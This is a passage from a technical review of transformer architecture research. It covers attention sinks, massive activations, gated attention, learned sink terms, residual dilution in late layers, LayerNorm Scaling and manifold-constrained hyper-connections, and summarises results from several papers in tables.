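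The Gemma test is weaker than it looks, because removing the marker may simply break the model. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from the input of a small model trained with it always in first position, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

Some evidence also conflicts with the prediction about length. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of heads with a strong sink. The share was 42% with texts of at most 256 tokens and 46% with texts of up to 4,096. It fell to 13% when the training loss left out roughly the first thousand positions of each text, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. They infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. A sink therefore seems to let a head do nothing, and preventing over-mixing is only one possible reason why that is useful.

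### Massive activations

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that grow to thousands of times the normal size. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that these entries are always the same ones in a given model and appear mostly at the first token or at punctuation. When Sun's team gave the attention layers learned bias parameters, the massive activations didn't form.

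Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how the huge values at the first token lead to the attention sink. One or two early sublayers write these values, which stay in the stream until a late sublayer cancels them. Normalisation shrinks nearly everything else at that position to almost zero. For example, (1000, 2, −1, 1) has a root mean square of 500 and becomes (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.002). With a different first token, the stream might be (1000, −3, 4, 0), which becomes (2, −0.006, 0.008, 0). Attention heads thus receive practically the same vector whatever the first token is, and can easily learn to use it as a fixed place to put their attention.

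But sinks don't require massive activations. When Sun and colleagues also normalised the output of each sublayer, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%). Perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8.

### The Qwen team's gates

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants of attention at Alibaba's Qwen team. They used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, and dense models with 1.7 billion. Their best design multiplies each head's output by a gate:

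$$y'_t = y_t \odot \sigma(W_g x_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the head's weighted mix of values at position $t$, before $W_O$ is applied, and $x_t$ is the normalised residual stream at that position. As with the smeared keys, $\sigma$ keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.02 at "Ben" would reduce the induction head's output there to almost nothing, without any sink.

They tried gates on the queries, keys, values, head outputs and final attention output. Gates on the head outputs and values helped most. To check that the extra parameters weren't responsible for the improvement, they also enlarged the baseline in three ways. All the mixture-of-experts models below were trained on 400 billion tokens.

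| Design | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| More key and value heads | 50 | 5.979 | 59.8 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| One gate per entry of each head's output | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 |

The best gate lowered perplexity by 0.265, compared with 0.073 when the same number of parameters was used for query heads. Using one gate per head gave most of the gain while adding only about 0.01% more parameters. Gating slowed the model by less than 2%.

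For the dense models, the team narrowed the MLPs so the totals matched exactly. The gains were smaller. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with gates and 6.180 without.

Gates also made training more stable. Among 48-layer dense models, doubling the learning rate raised the baseline's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20, but the gated model's only from 7.29 to 7.33. In a longer run with larger batches, the baseline failed to train at the higher rate. The gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08, compared with 7.36 for the baseline at a lower rate.

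Qiu and colleagues suspect that massive activations cause rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic, and gates reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. This can't be the whole explanation for the training instability, because capping the sublayers' outputs didn't make the ungated model stable at the high learning rate.

Gating helped most on long texts. The team first trained gated and ungated models to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored almost the same on RULER (79.8 and 79.5). They then used YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, to extend both to 128,000 tokens.

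| Tokens, after extension | RULER without gates | RULER with gates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 58.8 |

They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the new position encoding, whereas gates depend on the content of the current token. The gates made little difference within the original 32,000 tokens, so the result applies mainly to extending a model beyond the context length it was trained on.

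### Did removing the sinks help?

With the best gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qiu and colleagues began by comparing gates, partly because a more complicated design, Switch Heads, had kept its benefits when they reduced it to little more than a gate. They didn't design the gate to remove sinks and found that effect in later analysis, which is a reason for caution about crediting the gain to the missing sink.

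Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) had earlier added gates specifically to help heads do nothing. They wanted to remove extreme values so that models could run at lower numerical precision. Their design came from an observation about attention, but this is not evidence that the Qwen team's more accurate models did too.

Several of the Qwen variants provide a direct test, because they improved perplexity while leaving much of the sink in place.

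| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 0% |
| On each entry of the head output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 100% |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 88% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 85% |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 | 78% |
| Unable to close below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 48% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 41% |

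A gate whose value can't fall below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged and still gave nearly half the gain. Sharing the gates between heads left about two thirds of the sink and gave 85% of the gain. Sink removal therefore can't explain most of the gain.

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain from gating to a different cause. In standard attention, there is no nonlinearity between the value and output matrices, so together they form a single, fairly restricted linear map. A gate adds a nonlinearity between them, which lets the layer compute more. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output does the same with almost no new parameters, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the best gain. They attribute the rest to gates that stay nearly closed for most inputs, which could filter out irrelevant context.

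The reverse test supports the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues added gates to their 7-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, but perplexity fell only from 10.1 to 10.0. With one gate per head, the share was 6.4% and perplexity didn't change. They also found that sinks tend to be stronger in well-trained models. Doubling the training data lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the share of heads with a sink to 63%. Sinks seem to be a way for heads without gates to switch off, rather than a fault that directly harms prediction.

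Blocking the workaround without replacing it harms training. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Qwen team, tested caps on the residual stream's entries in a 2-billion-parameter model. Training broke down with a cap of 100. With gates in the attention layers, it succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. The gates themselves lowered the loss from 1.964 to 1.957, which reduced perplexity by about 0.7%, compared with 4.4% in the original mixture-of-experts test.

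The follow-up also reports that, even in gated models, a few entries of the stream remained large at almost every token. The team concluded that these entries let normalisation scale down all the others, and added a small gate after each normalisation to do this directly. In a 24-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.7 to 54.8, with more than a third of the rise coming from one maths test. A simpler version, with one gate value per token, reduced the large entries about as much but hardly improved performance. The observation again led to a useful component, but reducing the large entries wasn't what made the model better.

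Sinks may matter more for the long-context gain, but the team reported long-context results only for the ungated model and the best gate. Those results don't show how much of the gain comes from removing sinks and how much from the gate's other effects.

### Learned sink terms

A gate is one way to let a head do nothing. Another is to change the softmax so that its weights no longer have to add up to one. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term for each head:

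$$A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le t} e^{z_{t,k}}}$$

Here $z_{t,s}$ is the attention score and $b$ is the learned number, which works like an extra token with nothing to copy. If $b$ is 5 and the four tokens up to "Ben" score 0, those tokens receive only 2.6% of the attention in total, and the rest goes to $b$ and adds nothing to the output. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's proposal and the StreamingLLM paper, so the observation came before this design. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term.

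*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) measures how much this helps by comparing matched models, trained with three random seeds for each design. Some had a learned sink term, which lets a head do nothing, and some also had a gate computed from each value, which can filter out unhelpful content. The table gives the average reduction in loss.

| Parameters | Sink term alone | Further reduction from value gate |
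|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

The sink term's figure at 350 million parameters is unreliable because one seed produced most of it. At 124 million parameters, the sink term cut attention on the first token from 6.0% to 0.5%. A value gate alone left that attention at 7.1% but reduced the loss by 0.0091, more than the sink term did. So giving heads a way to turn off seems to help, but filtering what they copy can help just as much without removing the sink.

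Wang also added irrelevant vectors to the shortest values in each head. At a moderate strength, this raised the loss by 0.110 in the baseline, 0.021 in the model with the sink term, and 0.029 in the model with the value gate. The model with the sink term put less attention on the corrupted values (20% instead of 36%), whereas a gate can shrink them after the head has attended to them.

Wang found that 34% to 48% of attention in gpt-oss-20b goes to the learned term. Researchers disagree about whether the learned term also removes massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggested that gpt-oss still relies on them at the first token, because the learned term has no value vector that could supply a bias. The Qwen follow-up found no such extreme values, but its plots average over all layers, which could hide spikes in a few of them.

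### Adoption and the million-token question

The Qwen team put the output gate into Qwen3-Next. According to the Qwen follow-up, Qwen3-Next has weaker sinks than the other models examined, and its largest activation is 38.5, compared with over 1,000 in the earlier Qwen3-235B. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context window, also uses the gate in its full-attention layers.

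Rizwan and colleagues asked whether such mechanisms still remove sinks at that length. Despite its title, their study tests models of about a million parameters on at most 768 tokens. At the training length of 96 tokens, the gate reduced attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. In the ungated model, that share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across random seeds, so the reduction may be due to chance. The gates had hardly learned to close, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the Qwen team's model.

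The study's clearest result is that sinks depended on what the models were trained to predict. The ungated models had to recall an item from a sequence and also predict the next token at every position. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the same architecture only on the recalled answer, attention on the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, while recall stayed about the same. This supports the idea that sinks arise when heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to copy.

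Rizwan and colleagues have so far published only a plan for testing Kimi K3. They intend to measure its full-attention layers at seven lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens, and to count the sink problem as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length. The outcome is uncertain because K3 also uses attention residuals, which apply attention over layers rather than tokens, and *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found that these strengthened first-token sinks in a small Llama model.

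## Late layers that contribute little: residual dilution and normalisation

A gate lets a single head add nothing when it has nothing useful to copy. But in many large models, whole layers in the upper half seem to add little that other layers use. One suspected cause is that every layer adds to the same running sum, so each new addition is small relative to the growing total.

### Why each layer's share shrinks

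Let $u_k = a_k + m_k$ be the update that layer $k$ adds to the stream. Suppose that the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2 \approx \lVert h_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\lVert u_k\rVert^2 = \ell, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{\lVert u_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

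In residual dilution, the length of the residual stream grows as the square root of depth, and the size of each update relative to the stream shrinks as the inverse square root of depth.

| Layer | Length of the stream it reads | Relative size of its update | Angle by which it turns the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7° |

Equal update lengths are realistic at the start of training, because normalisation gives every sublayer an input of the same size. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same growth for Pre-LN models, with the variance of the stream's entries rising linearly with depth. If the updates tend to point the same way, the stream grows faster. If they all point exactly the same way, layer 64 adds only 1/64 of the length of its input.

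Dilution affects early layers too. After 64 layers, each update is about an eighth as long as the final stream, whichever layer wrote it. Layer 4 has an advantage because layer 5 reads its update while the stream is still short, and many more layers can then process the result. Late layers are also less sensitive to changes in the stream. Normalisation divides the stream by four times as much at layer 64 as at layer 4, so the same small change has only a quarter of the effect on the layer's input.

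Training can compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages this. Full compensation would also be self-defeating, because it would lengthen the residual stream that later layers have to match. If every layer from the fourth onward added a vector half as long as its input, the stream would grow by about 12% per layer, and layer 64 would have to write a vector some 800 times as long as layer 4's.

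### The drop halfway up

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The relative sizes stayed fairly steady through the first half, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions showed a similar drop.

Dilution alone doesn't predict this shape, since it should reduce the relative size by about 1% from layer 40 to layer 41. At the same point in the 70B model, the cosine between updates and the stream changes from mostly negative to positive, which suggests that the layers switch from erasing old content to strengthening it. So the drop looks more like a change in what the layers do than a gradual loss of influence.

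Layer-skipping experiments support this. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a second-half layer had a small effect on later layers, and almost none when they measured only the effect on later tokens. Apart from a few layers near the top, the second half seems to compute hardly anything that later tokens reuse. The architecture partly explains this, since only the heads in layers 76 to 80 can carry what layer 75 writes to another position, but it doesn't explain why layers 41 to 60 have so little effect.

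From about the middle of the model, logit lens predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction, and their top five tokens increasingly match the final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

These measurements on the 70B model come from only ten maths problems. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all ten, which makes the low scores of late layers more convincing, but so small a sample could easily miss a computation the model rarely uses. The pattern is also weaker in Qwen 3 models. The 32-billion-parameter version uses all its layers, and the late ones contribute more than the early ones. Since it is also a Pre-LN model, the standard design doesn't make weak late layers inevitable.

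*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same pattern in protein models and finds that it gets stronger as the models get larger. In a 15-billion-parameter model, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them.

### The same computation over more layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers to perform new computations or to divide the same work into smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters (28 layers) and 14 billion (48 layers). They trained a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one and measured how well each map predicted the large model's residual stream.

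The small model's stream best predicted the large model's layers at the same relative depth, with the middle of one matching the middle of the other. If the large model did something new in its last 20 layers, the small model's stream should have predicted those layers badly. Csordás and colleagues infer that the large model mostly spreads the small model's computation over more layers.

This is suggestive, but the maps cover just one pair of models and took 80 GPU-days to train. We should also expect some matching by relative depth, because both models start from the same kind of embedding and end by predicting the same token. And the part of the large model's stream that the maps fail to predict could contain new computation.

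*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) looked at more sizes of Qwen 2.5. It estimated effective depth by finding the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. It located this layer in three ways: where the average cosine turns positive, where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the two predictions' top five tokens exceeds 30%. The table gives the layer's position as a share of total depth, for instruction-tuned models answering school maths problems.

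| Parameters | Layers | By cosine | By difference in prediction | By top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the cosine measure, the share of effective layers stays about the same as models grow, so larger models have more effective layers but also more ineffective ones. The share depends far more on the choice of measure than on model size. In the largest model, 27% of the layers seem to do only refinement by the cosine measure, compared with 8% and 5% by the other two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the measure based on the difference in prediction gave 75% on a common-sense test and 7% on the maths problems.

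None of the three measures directly counts successive steps of computation, so they are better suited to comparing similar models than to deciding how many layers a model needs. In one comparison, models trained to write out long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than their counterparts without that training. Their better reasoning seems to come from writing more tokens rather than using more layers per token. Effective depth also changed little between easy and hard tasks, although *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that some models settle on a plausible answer earlier when the task is easier.

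### Why more layers still lower the loss

If extra layers mostly repeat the same kind of work, why do deeper models predict better? Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest that the layers average out one another's errors. They split the loss into parts that depend on width $m$, number of layers $L$ and amount of training data $D$, plus a part that no model can remove:

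$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

They fitted this formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, and got a depth exponent $\alpha_L$ of 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the depth part of the loss and leaves the other parts unchanged.

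Averaging across layers would produce that exponent. If each of $L$ layers makes roughly the same correction with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, their average has an error of variance $\sigma^2/L$. Near the best possible prediction, loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss also falls as $1/L$.

The internal measurements fit fairly well. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The rest were mostly first tokens, which stopped changing early. Across Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Dilution alone would make the average turn fall by about 29% for each doubling of depth, instead of 50%, and would also make the turns shrink from layer to layer within a model. Dilution therefore doesn't fully explain the small updates in Pythia.

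Another possibility is that the layers take small steps along a smooth path, and that more layers would follow it more precisely. To compare the two ideas, Liu and colleagues trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which produces a smooth path, the exponent rose towards 3 with enough training. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, as in the language models.

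This supports averaging but doesn't prove it, because the smooth case also gave an exponent of about 1 before training was complete. Averaging may also happen only within groups of layers. For example, one group might retrieve facts about a landmark and a later group might identify its city, with extra layers making each group more accurate. The model would then still compute in steps, but far fewer than it has layers.

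Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, offer a reason why layers might behave alike. Their small attention-only models had to find the two items in a text most similar to a query and average their labels, much like the second half of an induction head's job. With softmax attention, every layer could focus on the relevant items by itself, and the loss split exactly into two parts:

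$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

$A$ is the average error of a single layer's answer, and $C$ is the error that the layers share. If $A$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.4 with 4 layers, 0.25 with 16 and 0.21 with 64. Adding more layers can't bring it below 0.2. Without the softmax, attention couldn't single out the relevant items, and the loss levelled off at a much higher value after one or two layers.

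The main limitation is that the model's design builds in the averaging. Each layer works from the same unchanged items, and the model weights each layer's output by $1/L$. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs after relaxing some of these restrictions, but they caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

### Late layers still matter

Researchers first noticed weak late layers mainly through pruning, which deletes layers from a trained model to reduce the compute needed to run it. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed nearly half the layers of a Llama model and found that it still answered knowledge questions well, which made late layers look unnecessary.

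But a layer can be useful even if later layers don't use its output. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a late layer changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate lowers the training loss, even if a layer does nothing else. Csordás and colleagues still consider it wasteful to use half a model for this, because only the few most likely tokens matter in most practical uses.

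Mathematics is harder for that view to explain, because pruning hurts performance on maths much more than on knowledge questions. One explanation is that maths needs more successive steps, but Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Losing refinement might be enough to explain the damage. A multiple-choice answer needs only one correct token, but if a solution takes 100 tokens and every one must be right, lowering accuracy from 99% to 98% per token cuts the chance of a correct solution from 37% to 13%.

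The evidence therefore doesn't justify building shallower models, but the same layers might do more with a different design or different training.

### LayerNorm Scaling

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak late layers to Pre-LN. A small change in the stream passes straight through to a layer's output, and the layer also adds its own response to the change. Normalisation divides this response by the size of the stream, so as the stream grows, the response shrinks and the layer comes closer to passing on its input unchanged.

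They support this by training two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalise. In the Pre-LN model, deleting almost any layer after the first made little difference. In the Post-LN model, which uses an older arrangement that normalises the stream after each addition, the deep layers mattered most. But Post-LN is hard to train, and in their tests it failed at 250 million parameters and above.

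Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps Pre-LN but multiplies the normalised input of both sublayers in layer $\ell$ by a fixed factor:

$$\mathrm{Norm}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

This adds no parameters and needs no tuning. The table compares the resulting perplexities with those for standard Pre-LN and for scaled initialisation, an existing method that starts training with smaller weights in some of the layers' matrices.

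| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-LN | Scaled initialisation | LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | | 15.71 |

In a separate test of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. These are large gains for such a small change, and they followed from an observation about layers in earlier pruning results. However, the training runs were short, and this model saw only about three tokens per parameter.

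### Was the weakness of late layers really the problem?

LayerNorm Scaling makes the inputs to late layers smaller, so it isn't obvious why it should strengthen those layers. Under the assumptions of the dilution calculation, and if a sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer $\ell$ starts training with an update of length $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The stream then grows much more slowly, but the size of the update relative to the stream still falls, from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at layers 4, 16 and 64 to 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05. Any increase in the late layers' influence therefore has to develop during training.

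In the 130-million-parameter model, LayerNorm Scaling apparently made the deep layers contribute more. It held the variance in the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. Deleting deep layers did more damage than in the Pre-LN model, and the residual streams of neighbouring layers differed more in direction.

Even so, the comparison with scaled initialisation casts doubt on whether controlling the variance caused most of LayerNorm Scaling's gain. Scaled initialisation achieved 71% of that gain at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million, although the variance in deep layers still grew greatly during training. Combining the two methods worked no better than LayerNorm Scaling alone, and was clearly worse at 250 million parameters. Scaled initialisation is also the more relevant baseline, because many models already use it. At 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.96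 with OLMo's version of scaled initialisation and 2.85 with LayerNorm Scaling.

Where the factor is applied also matters more than expected from the explanation. Applying $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ to the sublayers' outputs instead of their inputs shrinks the updates just as directly, but it lowered perplexity only from 26.73 to 26.53. In an image model, scaling the outputs worked better, raising accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8%, while scaling the inputs lowered it to 66.4%.

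LayerNorm Scaling has done less well in longer training runs. Kapl and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and found a loss of 1.97 with LayerNorm Scaling and 1.96 without it. Adding LayerNorm Scaling lowered accuracy from 13.8% to 11.0% on maths word problems but raised it from 34.8% to 44.4% on a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks. It also made the model rely less on its late layers, the opposite of the intended effect. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), the loss with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas standard Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. Tuning the learning rate for each design didn't prevent this.

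Kapl and colleagues used a different method to get more use out of late layers, growing the model during training while keeping standard Pre-LN. On one reasoning task, the conventional model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The better of the two grown models scored higher on reasoning tests than the conventional model, but both had a loss of 1.96.

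## New residual connections: parallel streams and attention over layers

LayerNorm Scaling and grown models both keep the plain sum, in which every sublayer reads the embedding and all earlier outputs with equal weight. Several newer designs replace that sum. Hyper-connections use several residual streams, with learned weights for reading from, writing to and mixing them. Attention residuals and some related designs give each sublayer its own weighted mix of earlier outputs. Both ideas have reached very large models. DeepSeek-V4 uses a form of hyper-connections, and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals.

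### Several streams side by side

Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections in 2024 to avoid a trade-off in earlier residual designs between vanishing gradients and nearly identical vectors in deep layers. Researchers find that similarity by comparing a model's internal vectors, so the design came at least partly from studying the inside of transformers.

At each position the model keeps $n$ vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$. Let $\ell$ count sublayers, and let $F_\ell$ be the attention or MLP unit together with its normalisation. In slightly different notation from that of Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, the update is

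$$X_{\ell+1} = M_\ell X_\ell + w_\ell\, F_\ell(r_\ell^{\top} X_\ell)$$

The read weights $r_\ell$ combine the streams into the layer's input, the write weights $w_\ell$ distribute the layer's output over the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $M_\ell$ mixes the streams. Each has a learned constant part and a part that depends on the current streams, so the weights can differ from token to token. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection.

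Take two streams, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 1), with read weights 0.2 and 0.8. The sublayer receives 0.2A + 0.8B = (0.4, 0.8). Suppose it outputs (0, 2), the write weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and mixing moves a tenth of each stream into the other.

| Step | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After mixing | (1.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| After writing | (1.8, 1.1) | (0.2, 3.9) |

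A later sublayer that reads only B receives (0.2, 3.9), while one that reads only A receives (1.8, 1.1). With a single stream, both would receive the same vector. The attention and MLP units still handle vectors of the usual length, so the amount of arithmetic hardly changes.

### A signal amplified 3,000 times

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. With plain hyper-connections, the loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the gradients became unstable at the same time.

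Xie and colleagues traced the problem to the mixing matrices. An early sublayer's output passes through the mixing matrix of every later sublayer, so its final size depends on the product of all those matrices. To measure the amplification, they added up the absolute values in each row of the product and took the largest total. For gradients, which travel backwards, they used columns. An ordinary residual stream scores exactly 1 on this measure, while the 27-billion-parameter model reached peaks of about 3,000.

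It doesn't take an extreme matrix to do this. If every sublayer multiplied the streams by

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

each row would add up to 1.3, and after 30 sublayers the amplification would be $1.3^{30}$, or about 2,600.

The remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The row condition makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, and the column condition ensures that mixing leaves the total over all streams unchanged. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth. mHC also keeps the read and write weights positive so that streams can't cancel each other out.

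To get such a matrix, the model makes all the entries positive and then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. This is the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.50\\0.20&0.50\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.62&0.38\\0.29&0.71\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots\to\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.33\\0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}$$

After one round, the rows add up to 1 but the columns add up to about 0.90 and 1.10. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, which leaves small errors. Over the whole model, these compound to a maximum amplification of about 1.6.

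The training problems disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual stream. The table compares the three 27-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual stream | Plain hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
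| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

mHC clearly started from a measurement of signal size, and the same measurement afterwards showed the fault repaired. But the fault was one that hyper-connections had introduced, since an ordinary residual stream never amplifies anything in this way. Repairing it also accounts for little of the gain over the ordinary design. Plain hyper-connections already provided 3.6 of the 4.5 points, in spite of the amplification. The constraint mattered mostly because it made larger training runs safer. In models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the advantage in loss shrank only slightly with size.

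DeepSeek then used mHC in both models described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller has 284 billion parameters. Both also differ from DeepSeek-V3 in their attention layers and optimiser, so we can't tell from their scores how much mHC contributed.

### What makes hyper-connections work

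In an early test by Xie and colleagues, unconstrained mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 when the read and write weights were also learned. Mixing therefore looked like the most important part. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is still true when the mixing matrices are doubly stochastic. The tests used mixture-of-experts models with four streams and 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. In the table, "fixed" weights are the same for every stream.

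| Read weights | Write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | | | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
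| Learned | Fixed | None | 1.678 | 52.8 |
| Fixed | Learned | None | 1.676 | 53.6 |

Either unconstrained mixing or learned read and write weights alone can give nearly the whole gain. Doubly stochastic mixing adds almost nothing to it. So mHC's better predictions come from its read and write weights, while its doubly stochastic constraint makes the model stable.

The two models that show no gain should compute practically the same thing as the baseline. In the model with fixed read and write weights, every sublayer reads the average of the streams and writes its output equally to all of them. Doubly stochastic mixing leaves the average unchanged, so the average behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream. In the model with fixed write weights and no mixing, the streams start as copies of the embedding and stay identical. Learned read weights can then only rescale the input, and normalisation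 undoes that. Yet the benchmark averages of these two models and the baseline range from 52.4 to 52.8, so a difference of 0.4, like the one between mHC and the version without mixing, could easily be chance.

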